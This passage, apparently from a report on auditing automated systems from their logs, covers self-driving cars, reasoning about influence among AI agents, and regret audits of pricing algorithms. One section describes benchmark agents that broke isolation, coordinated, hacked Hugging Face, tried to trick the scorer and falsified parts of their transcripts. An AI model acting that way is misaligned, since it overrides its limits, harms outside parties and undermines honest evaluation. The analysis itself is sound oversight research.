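| Of these, events with a real hazard ahead | 190 | 190 |
| Share in which the driver behind hits the car | 5% | 1% |
| Times hit from behind | 10 | 10 |

Fleet B brakes hard for no good reason 810 times per million miles, and Fleet A does so 10 times. Their crash counts match because Fleet B's cars are given more distance by other drivers, who may have learned to expect the braking. If those drivers became even more careful and only 0.5 percent of these braking events led to a crash, Fleet B's crash count would halve without any change to its software.

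Legal fault doesn't answer the question either. Police and insurers usually blame the driver behind for not leaving enough room, but even when that driver follows too closely, whether there is a crash can depend on how hard the automated car brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 15 metres apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never shrinks below about 9.6 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at roughly 11 metres per second.

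A crash report alone can sometimes rule out the car's braking as a cause, for example if the car had been stopped at a red light for ten seconds. If the car had only just braked, an investigator needs to know how hard it braked, how close the following driver was, and above all what the software was braking for, because the deceleration and damage can be the same whether it detected a child in the road or misread a shadow.

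## In a group of interacting AI agents, whose rule explains the behaviour?

Waymo's and Uber's investigators knew which car's action they had to explain. Explaining behaviour is harder when hundreds of AI agents read each other's messages and then all do the same thing. They may act alike because they run the same model or received the same instructions, or because each responds to the others. Social scientists have the same difficulty explaining why people in a group act alike.

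### Manski's reflection problem

Students at a school where many drop out are more likely to drop out themselves. They may be responding to what their classmates do, or to what their classmates are like, such as their classmates' family income. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) calls the first an endogenous effect and the second an exogenous effect.

For a group of AI agents, let aᵢ be how much effort agent i puts into some joint project and xᵢ a trait of that agent, such as the difficulty of its task. Let ā and x̄ be the group averages, and let uᵢ be everything else, which averages to zero in a large group. Then:

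- aᵢ = α + βā + γx̄ + δxᵢ + uᵢ
- ā = (α + (γ + δ)x̄) / (1 − β)
- aᵢ = α / (1 − β) + [(γ + βδ) / (1 − β)] x̄ + δxᵢ + uᵢ

The first line is the agents' rule. Averaging it over the group and solving for ā gives the second line, and substituting that back gives the third. The average action is a linear function of the average trait, so a log can reveal only their combined influence, (γ + βδ) / (1 − β). With δ = 1, these three rules fit the same log if α adjusts to match:

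| Response to others' actions, β | Response to others' traits, γ | Combined coefficient on x̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop the project. Suppose a new instruction lowers every agent's effort by 1 before the agents react to each other. Average effort then falls by 2 under the first rule, because each agent also responds to the others' reduced effort, but by only 1 under the third rule.

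Manski called this the reflection problem, after the reflection in a mirror, because the group average is calculated from the same individual behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The 1991 paper shows that inference can fail even if γ is known to be zero. The combined coefficient is then βδ / (1 − β), and an auditor who knows δ can solve for β, but only if agents' traits differ within groups and average traits differ between groups. If all members of a group are identical, xᵢ always equals x̄ and the auditor can't separate the two terms. Copies of one model with one prompt are close to this case. If every group has the same average, x̄ never changes, so the auditor can't estimate its effect. This happens when a developer assigns tasks at random to large groups.

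The auditor also has to know who influences whom. Manski proves that a researcher who doesn't know how people form their reference groups can't infer those groups from their behaviour, or even establish that they influence each other. The derivation assumes that no hidden factor affects a whole group at once. A software update that reached only some groups, for example, would look like social influence.

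### Group structures and timing that help

Cohen-Cole (2004) shows that the two effects can be separated in a model where people respond to more than one group. A chain of agents illustrates why. If A reads only B's messages and B reads only C's, the difficulty of C's task can affect A only through what B does. If a one-unit increase in that difficulty raises B's effort by 1.2 and A's by 0.6, A's response to B's effort is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The difficulty of C's task is an instrument, as defined earlier. There is no such chain when everyone reads a public board, because A then sees C's messages directly.

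Timing can also help distinguish the rules if agents respond to what others did a moment ago. Suppose α is zero, every trait is 1, and nobody is working on the project at the start. Under the first rule in the table, average effort climbs from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. Under the third rule, it is 2 from the first step. Once the group has settled, the two rules are indistinguishable again, so the auditor needs a record of how the behaviour began. A hidden influence that spreads gradually could still produce the same climb.

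### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Hundreds of agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The main outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They worked mainly from two records:

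- more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board
- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works

That is far more than an external auditor usually gets, and it was nearly complete for the agents it covered. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated these from moments when an agent had learned the time. In checks, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Such estimates can show the order of events over a day, but often can't show which of two agents acted first.

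About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on the board, or 58 percent, took part in the attack. That percentage understates how readily agents joined, because some runs had ended before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined.

To learn why, METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag each reason they found. An agent could have several:

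| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that scored the benchmark, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
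| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for around 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

### Disposition, prompt or messages?

An agent's disposition is its decision rule, and its prompt and the messages it reads are inputs to that rule. Copies of one model with the same settings share a rule. An auditor therefore has to ask which changes to an agent's inputs would have kept it out of the attack, and whether another model would have joined given the same inputs.

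The shared prompt instructed agents to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. It did not instruct them to carry out the attack. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR likewise found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. The difficulty of the tasks helps explain which agents came to the board, but it explains less about why agents there joined the attack.

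The timing is the strongest evidence that messages influenced the agents. On the morning of 11 July, one agent made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board who were taking part then rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Their model and original instructions hadn't changed, so neither can explain by itself why they joined when they did.

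However, the rise doesn't show that agents were copying each other, because each may have read the same post and decided independently that the attack was now worth trying. In Manski's terms, the post was an event that affected the whole group at once. An auditor could try to separate the two explanations by comparing agents that read about the breakthrough at a similar time but had seen different numbers of others join. METR traced many messages to their readers, which would make this comparison possible, but did not report one.

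There is some evidence that the model mattered too. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The most complete set of transcripts from the board includes 1,074 copies of the internal model and 122 copies of Sol. On these rounded figures, about six in ten copies of the internal model joined the attack, compared with three in ten copies of Sol. But the copies of Sol may also have had different tasks or budgets, or been active at different times. OpenAI trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration among agents, according to a passage from the company's report quoted by CyberScoop. A model trained this way might respond more strongly to messages, in which case its disposition and the messages would together explain its behaviour.

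Some agents that saw the board refused to join the attack. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's report in which one agent wrote of the attack, "clearly unethical. We won't". So seeing the board was not enough to make every agent join. Different tasks, different messages or randomness in how models generate text could explain the refusals.

The transcripts also leave out the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board, because OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with it. Without those agents, METR couldn't compare similar agents with and without messages. It also couldn't run the internal model again to create the comparison, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

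*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) makes such a comparison with other agents. In one condition, a line in the agents' configuration listed a shared message board. In the control, the line listed a read-only mirror instead, although the board was still running. Listing the board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed its key to another. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents will use a channel they know about, but not the claim that one agent's breakthrough draws the others into an attack.

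*Fixed or just hidden?* reports that OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of messages between agents, persistence, and tasks that seemed impossible. The logs are consistent with this explanation, but they can't show how many agents would have joined if one of the three factors had been missing.

### Which agent made the decisive mistake?

Many failures in groups of agents are small. For example, a team of five agents might return a wrong answer because one of them misread a table. Developers would like software to find that mistake in the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step.

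The decisive step is the earliest one whose error causes the failure. Naming the agent is easier than finding that step because one agent may act many times, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

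Newer work has improved on the second figure. *DeFA* (October 2026) tested a simple baseline in which a language model reads the log one step at a time. In its best published run, the baseline named the right agent in 46.7 percent of cases and the exact step in 27.2 percent. It came within three steps in 60.9 percent, but that window spans seven steps, which may be most of a short log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a specialised method that models how errors spread from one agent to the next. This method named the step more accurately than the earlier methods it was tested against, but all the methods in that comparison were still markedly worse at naming the step than at naming the agent.

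Long logs are especially difficult. When a small language model read logs from the benchmark's hand-built systems, many of its predictions were more than 30 steps away from the true step (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026). Stronger models may do better. The runs are also dated, since they came from agents built on GPT-4o (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026).

The labels in Who&When depend on people judging afterwards which error was decisive. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, uses interventions instead. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the inserted error is known to have caused the failure.

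Even so, a single label can hide how agents share responsibility. Suppose a planner's error makes a run fail only because a checker doesn't catch it. The benchmark would name the planner because it introduced the error. But a better checker would also have prevented the failure, and a developer who wants to fix the system needs to know how much of the damage depended on the checker's response.

### Effects that pass through other agents

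Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. In their main example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the clinician accepted the AI's suggestion of treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would have lived had the AI suggested E. This doesn't show that E was the better treatment, because the clinician might have distrusted E and replaced it with a third treatment that saved the patient.

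To tell these apart, the method compares three versions of events:

1. The AI suggests E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did.
3. The AI suggests C and keeps to all its real later actions, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the change in the probability of survival from version 2 to version 3. In the example, the clinician in version 3 overrides C with the third treatment and the patient lives, so the whole benefit of suggesting E came through the clinician. If the clinician would have accepted E, version 3 would end in death like version 2, and this effect would be zero.

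In a simulation of this setting, Triantafyllou and colleagues identified alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success in failed treatments by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly well, close to 40 percent of these actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An auditor who attributed the whole improvement to the AI's choice would often be wrong.

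The effect generally can't be identified from logs when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Experiments don't remove the difficulty, because the method depends on what the same agent would have done in two situations, and any one run shows only one of them. Suppose that in an invented experiment, 40 percent of agents join an attack without a certain message and 80 percent join with it. Of every 100 agents that read the message, 80 join and 20 stay out. Without the message, 40 of the 100 would have joined. At most 20 of those 40 can be among the agents that stay out after reading it, so between 20 and 40 of the 80 would have joined anyway. The message therefore made the difference for between 40 and 60 agents, and more data would not narrow the range.

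Triantafyllou and colleagues obtain a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity. This means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that raising the random influence on it never lowers its value, whatever the situation. The analyst must know that order. In the example, the assumption implies that the message never deters an agent that would otherwise have joined, so the answer is 40. The random influences on different variables must also be independent, which rules out a hidden cause shared by several agents. The analyst also needs a full record of states and actions, and the probabilities of each agent's actions.

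In another simulation, the researchers deliberately used a wrong order, and their estimates could be far off. The right order is hard to determine for AI agents that exchange text, because thousands of possible messages have no natural ranking. An auditor could simplify each action to joining or not joining, but a message might well attract some agents and put others off, since the agent that refused on ethical grounds had just read what the others were doing.

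### Can an auditor trust what the agents wrote?

Manski lists three sources of evidence on social influence: experiments that assign people to groups, records of behaviour, and what people say about why they act. Chain of thought resembles the third, and it changed the explanation in the Hugging Face case. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face inferred from its own forensic evidence that the agents' goal was to steal solutions. METR had access to the agents' reasoning and concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

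The reasoning also explained why agents kept going when they already had answers that would have passed. They mistakenly thought OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. An auditor who saw only the actions could hardly have guessed that the agents held this false belief. Bellot and colleagues showed that this kind of gap in knowledge about a system's internal model can make its behaviour unpredictable.

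An agent's stated reason may not be the cause of its action. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This mentions both the task and the other agents, but doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. An auditor who took those remarks as part of the rule would have predicted far more restraint than the agents showed.

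The record may be unreliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained actions or results that the agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. METR found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler ones. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their chain of thought found none. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models haven't learned to adapt them to whoever might read them. If a developer did penalise incriminating reasoning, training could favour models that leave it out. *Fixed or just hidden?* describes this general danger of penalties.

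METR couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts by hand, so it delegated most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies sometimes made things up or missed large amounts of data, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no clear case of a copy lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. These problems affect the counts of messages and participants less than the motives the copies attributed to agents, because METR could check many of the counts against the board itself.

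An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the circumstance it cites. If an agent writes that it is joining because its task is impossible, the auditor can give a fresh copy the same messages with a solvable task and see whether it still joins. Repeating the run many times would account for randomness in the model's output. The test requires a working copy of the model and the exact inputs. For the internal model that carried out most of the attack, METR had the inputs, with small gaps, but no working copy.

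## Can a regulator judge a rule from its record without reconstructing it?

METR couldn't rerun the model behind most of the attack, so it couldn't test why the agents had joined. A competition regulator may not need a working copy of a pricing algorithm if it only asks whether the seller's prices met a standard of competitive conduct in the market the seller faced. The regulator then doesn't have to work out which rule set the prices, or how rivals would have reacted to different prices.

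### High prices and forced price cuts

Firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting each other. But high prices can also come from high costs, strong demand or a badly designed algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. It cites an earlier simulation in which algorithms raised prices by restricting their output. The effect was even larger for short-sighted algorithms with no memory, which couldn't have punished a rival.

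Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market. Q-learning builds a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, which here was the pair of prices from the previous period. The algorithms couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was about 1.47, and two firms acting as a monopoly would have charged about 1.93. The algorithms usually settled between those two prices, and on average earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought.

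The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and prices typically returned to their old level after five to seven periods. A record of steady high prices would not have shown this response, just as a log of constant cooperation couldn't show tit for tat.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute what the experiment shows, because strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same pattern of prices after a forced cut. With 15 possible prices for each seller, there are 225 possible situations, and prices that return to their earlier level within seven periods pass through only a handful of them. A different cut might have been profitable. The algorithms also needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. The journal version concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too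 slowly to matter for a firm's objective.

### Regret as a standard of conduct

A regulator with only a record can't force a price cut. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose instead to measure the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with different prices.

Let xₜ(p) be the quantity that the seller would have sold in round t at price p, with rivals' prices in that round held fixed. If each unit costs c, the seller's profit is uₜ(p) = (p − c)xₜ(p). For a seller that actually charged pₜ in each of T rounds:

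- best-in-hindsight regret = max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]
- calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

The first formula compares the seller's profit with the profit from the best single price. In the second, σ assigns a replacement to each price the seller used and may leave some prices unchanged.

Suppose a seller with a cost of $2 per unit charges $6 on two days and $4 on the next two. The table uses invented numbers and includes what the seller would have sold at the price it didn't charge, which nobody would normally know.

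| Day | Price charged | Units sold at $4 | Units sold at $6 | Profit at $4 | Profit at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | 10 | 3 | $20 | $12 |
| 2 | $6 | 9 | 4 | $18 | $16 |
| 3 | $4 | 8 | 6 | $16 | $24 |
| 4 | $4 | 10 | 4 | $20 | $16 |

The seller earned $64. It would have earned $74 by charging $4 every day and $68 by charging $6 every day, so its best-in-hindsight regret is 10/4, or $2.50 a day. The best replacement rule swaps the two prices and earns $78, so the calibrated regret is 14/4, or $3.50 a day. Picking the better price separately for each day would have earned $82, but neither measure uses that total as its benchmark. A replacement must apply to every day the seller charged the original price.

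A seller with low calibrated regret is responding about as profitably as it can to the market, including its rivals' current prices. A colluding seller passes up profitable undercutting round after round, so its regret stays high. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, in which no seller could expect to gain by replacing one of its prices with another. Hartline and colleagues treat this as competitive. A seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and may use private information, such as a hotel's knowledge of weekday demand. The researchers call the result "plausible" non-collusion because the regulator doesn't know the seller's cost, and accepts any cost within a realistic range that makes the regret low.

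The regulator doesn't have to model how rivals react, because the formulas hold rivals' prices fixed. This is also the most contestable part of the proposal. A seller that declines to undercut because it correctly expects a price war would fail the test, even though its high price is the best choice for long-run profit. Hartline and colleagues intend this, since they regard equilibria that depend on such threats as collusive. US courts have been reluctant to go that far. In a 1988 case that they quote, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could make a firm ignore its rivals' probable response to its prices. Hartline and colleagues reply that algorithms with low calibrated regret are available for any market conditions, so it is reasonable to expect sellers to use one.

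### Why the best single price is too weak a benchmark

When a seller has only two prices to choose from, its calibrated regret is positive exactly when its best-in-hindsight regret is positive. With three or more prices, a colluding seller can have positive calibrated regret without positive best-in-hindsight regret.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers charge 0.66, but the first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30. The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would earn about 0.177. It has no best-in-hindsight regret because the profit from recognising these buyers more than offsets the loss from not undercutting. If it replaced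 0.66 with 0.60 and kept the 0.30 price, it would earn about 0.191, so its calibrated regret is positive.

The weaker standard also lets an opponent steer the algorithm. Many common learning algorithms mostly choose whichever action has the best total so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows how to exploit this in an abstract game. With one set of numbers, the learner's payoffs are:

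| Opponent's move | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Down | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent plays Up for 1,000 rounds. The learner chooses Left, whose total reaches 100, while Mid's falls to −1,000. The opponent then plays Down for 1,000 rounds. After the first 100 of these, Left's total is back to zero and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn 1 in every round, but its total is still −900 and takes the remaining 900 rounds to return to zero. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds. Committing to a fixed mix of moves would have earned it an average of at most 0 per round.

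The learner earns nothing over all 2,000 rounds, and no single action would have earned anything either, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. Its calibrated regret is 900/2,000, or 0.45, because Mid would have earned 900 in the rounds when the learner played Right. An algorithm designed for low calibrated regret keeps separate totals for the rounds in which it chose each action, so its totals would have shown Mid's advantage soon after it moved to Right.

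*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that the same weakness exists in a pricing market, even when neither seller has private information. One seller steers the other into charging high prices for a fixed share of the rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet the best-in-hindsight regret of both shrinks to zero, so a regulator who tests for that kind of regret would pass them both. Calibrated regret can't vanish for both sellers while they earn that much, but it can vanish for the one being steered, so the regulator has to audit every seller.

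### What the seller has to record

For each round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave each possible price, the price it drew, and its sales at that price. The regulator uses this record to estimate what the seller would have sold at the other prices. It divides the sales in each round by the probability of the price drawn, so sales at rarely drawn prices get more weight. If a seller charges $4 in a random tenth of rounds and sells 10 units each time, the regulator counts 10/0.1 = 100 units for those rounds and none for the others, an average of 10 per round.

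Rivals' reactions don't bias this estimate, because a rival can't know the result of the random draw when it sets its own price for the same round. This requires rounds short enough that no rival can change its price before the round's sales are complete. If the seller never charges $4, the regulator has no direct evidence of how much the seller would have sold at that price, so the 2024 test requires every price to have a nonzero chance of being charged in every round. Sellers can meet this requirement by adding a small share of random prices to an existing algorithm, which slightly reduces profit.

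The regulator sets a target regret r and passes the seller if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kp̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, π the lowest probability given to any price, and α the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. With two prices, a highest price of 1, a target of 0.05, a lowest probability of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of error, T is about 166 million. Since the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of T, a seller with fewer than about 41 million rounds would fail even if its estimated regret were zero. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit needs a great deal of data and consider it best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

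### Prices the seller never charged

Some competitive sellers have good reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a shop that charges $2.99 and never $3.00. The 2025 refinement lets them pass without trying every price. The regulator calculates pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret compatible with the data. It assumes that raising a price never increases sales, so sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the nearest lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the regulator assumes that every buyer would have bought. The bounds on the medical AI's treatments likewise allowed for the best and worst results in unobserved cases.

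At worst, the shop would have sold as much at $3.00, which adds only a cent per unit to its regret. Larger gaps add more. If the seller in the table never tries $5, the regulator has to assume that it would have sold 19 units at that price on days 1 and 2, for a profit of $57 instead of the $28 it actually earned. The seller would have to charge $5 occasionally to show that demand at that price is lower.

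A seller therefore can't pass by withholding evidence. Hartline and colleagues prove that their method is at least as permissive as any audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting calibrated regret. If the seller's algorithm changes slowly, the regulator can estimate unavailable price probabilities from how often each price appears within a period.

### Passing with the wrong cost

The seller charged $6 on days 1 and 2 in the table. With its true cost of $2, it earned $28 over those two days and would have earned $38 at $4, so its regret for that period is $5 a day. With a cost of $3, it would have earned $21 at $6 and $19 at $4, so it would have no regret. If the regulator can't rule out a cost of $3, the seller passes. A seller can exploit this by giving its algorithm an inflated cost and then pricing as a competitive firm with that cost would.

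A seller can also avoid being flagged without deceiving the regulator. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that knew their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, so a regulator who considered that cost plausible would not have flagged the seller.

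This comparison leaves out the audit's margin of error. Each seller drew a random price in only 1 percent of rounds, and those draws were spread over 19 prices. After a million rounds, the margin would therefore be about 150 at 95 percent confidence, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. Under the full rule, which includes this margin, neither this seller nor a perfectly competitive one with the same record could have passed.

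Outside evidence might remove the ambiguity about costs, though more data wouldn't. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market and requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the cost each client enters.

### What a pass or a fail leaves open

The audit evaluates one run of an algorithm. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes the audit, even if the regulator knows about the coin. They prove that no method can reliably estimate the regret of the whole algorithm, including the coin flip, from its record. This holds even if the algorithm tries every price, because the record contains nothing about the branch that didn't run.

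The verdict also depends on the rivals in the record. A tit-for-tat seller facing a rival that always charges the competitive price will soon charge it too, and pass the audit. With a more cooperative rival, the same seller could keep prices high. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) found a large effect of this kind when they matched Q-learning policies that had trained in pairs with new partners. Average profit fell from 0.65 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. Audits of the two sets of records could well reach opposite verdicts, even though the policies were the same.

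A failed audit doesn't establish that the seller's rule is collusive either. The Q-learning sellers in the cost simulation kept no record of past prices, so they couldn't have learned tit for tat. According to Hartline, such algorithms reach high prices through statistical mistakes, because they treat a market full of learning rivals as if it were stable. Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit will fail sellers who merely optimise badly, and argue that a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use such an algorithm. That may justify requiring sellers to pass, but it doesn't make a failed audit evidence of a threat or an agreement. Conversely, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that audits of one seller's record, including regret audits, can miss coordination that is visible only across sellers.

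Under current US law, the regulator usually has to prove that competitors agreed with each other. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the key question in recent cases about pricing software. It also summarises the November 2025 consent judgment against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may use only historical data at least 12 months old, must limit its reports to statewide figures, and has a court-appointed monitor. These terms restrict the information competitors share through the software, whereas a regret audit would test the resulting prices. Making a failed audit unlawful in itself, as Hartline and colleagues propose, would require a new legal standard.

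### Asking the algorithm directly

Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest an intermediate method for regulators who can query a fixed copy of each seller's pricing policy but can't see its code or training data. The regulator queries each policy for the price it would set in every situation, then draws an arrow from each situation to the one that follows. The resulting strategy graph includes responses that never appeared in the market.

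A game with two firms and three prices has 101 equilibria. In the fully collusive ones, most situations lead back to the high price through a single punishment state. One measure of this pattern is the number of situations whose path passes through the busiest state outside the final outcome. That number is 1 in every competitive equilibrium and at least 5, out of a possible 8, in every fully collusive one. Across 1,800 runs of Q-learning with 15 prices, the measure had a 0.67 correlation with profits above the competitive level. A regulator can use it without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

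Eschenbaum and Meylahn present this as a screen for choosing which policies to investigate further, since a bottleneck in the graph can have innocent causes. The measure also misses sellers who punish undercutting by permanently abandoning high prices. Of the 28 equilibria that counted as competitive, 27 contained a high price protected in this way, although policies learned by trial and error rarely did.

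The number of queries can also become impractical. Two sellers who choose among 15 prices and remember one period can face 225 situations, but five sellers who remember two periods can face about 577 billion. The regulator must also verify that the copy it queries is the policy the seller uses. Hartline and colleagues raise a similar concern about testing algorithms on simulated inputs, and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a company can hide misconduct from a test.

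## Which records, tests and access make the rule identifiable?

A regulator who can query a fixed copy of a pricing policy can test it in situations that never arose in the market. Most auditors have no such copy, and what they should request instead depends on why the log was insufficient. If a self-driving car's log includes no case of another driver contesting a gap, more precise timestamps won't help. Staging merges for a week could supply those cases, but it wouldn't help if the car had been following a remote agent's message that nobody kept.

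| Why the log falls short | What repairs it | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing | Records of detected objects, predictions and remote messages | Inputs that nobody thought to record |
| Actions and reactions share an entry | Timestamps finer than at least one side's reaction time | Hidden influences that last for many entries |
| Several software versions are mixed together | The version number on every entry | Which change within a release mattered |
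| Other agents react to the system | Encounters in which a tester sets the other side's moves at random | How people would adapt over months |
| Inputs never vary separately, or a situation never occurs | Staged encounters, or the real software running on altered recordings | Whether the artificial scene resembles the real one |
| There are too many situations to test | Access to code, model weights and design documents | Whether anyone can understand them |

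### Fuller logs

The NTSB explained Uber's crash largely from the software's record of what it had detected and predicted, which video of the crash didn't show. In the school-bus recall, a logged prediction would likewise show whether the software failed to detect the stop arm or wrongly predicted that the car was blocking the bus.

An auditor has to be careful with records that include an autonomous car's predictions, because a prediction lies between the inputs and the action. Suppose that whenever a school bus folds its stop arm, the software predicts that the bus is about to leave, and whenever the software predicts this, the car drives on. Among entries with the same prediction, the stop arm makes no difference to what the car does, so an auditor who puts both the arm and the prediction into one regression would wrongly conclude that the car ignores stop arms. The auditor can test whether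 the arm matters by leaving the prediction out, and can find which stage failed by fitting one model from the scene to the prediction and another from the prediction to the action.

Clocks also have to agree across records. In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, a vehicle passed the bus between the car's question and the remote agent's answer. If the remote centre's clock had been several seconds off, the combined record could show the vehicle passing after the answer, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the vehicle could not have misled the agent.

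### What current rules require

The United States has no federal rule on what driving software must record. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) notes that the country has no counterpart to the EU's regulation of automated driving systems. NHTSA's order covers what companies report after a crash, and a 2025 amendment narrowed it. If another vehicle hits an automated car, nobody is hurt and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, the company usually no longer has to report the crash. NHTSA says it wanted to filter out collisions with stationary cars. The change also usually excludes light rear-end collisions after an automated car brakes hard, which would be evidence of how these cars brake and how other drivers respond. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly with redactions and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

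The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, on EUR-Lex, specify a log of 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, aborted lane changes, and messages to and from a remote operator. Each entry must contain the date, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. Times are given to the nearest second, accurate to within one second, and entries that share a timestamp must show their order.

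Such a log could help to separate the two school-bus faults, since a car that had asked a remote operator for help would have entries for the request and the reply. But the list doesn't include detected objects, predictions or the movements of other road users. Cars must store the start of a lane change only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds, so uneventful merges can be missing from the log, and the auditor again lacks the totals needed to calculate rates. The rules recommend storage for 2,500 timestamps over six months, or about 14 a day. A log with ten entries per second would fill that in just over four minutes.

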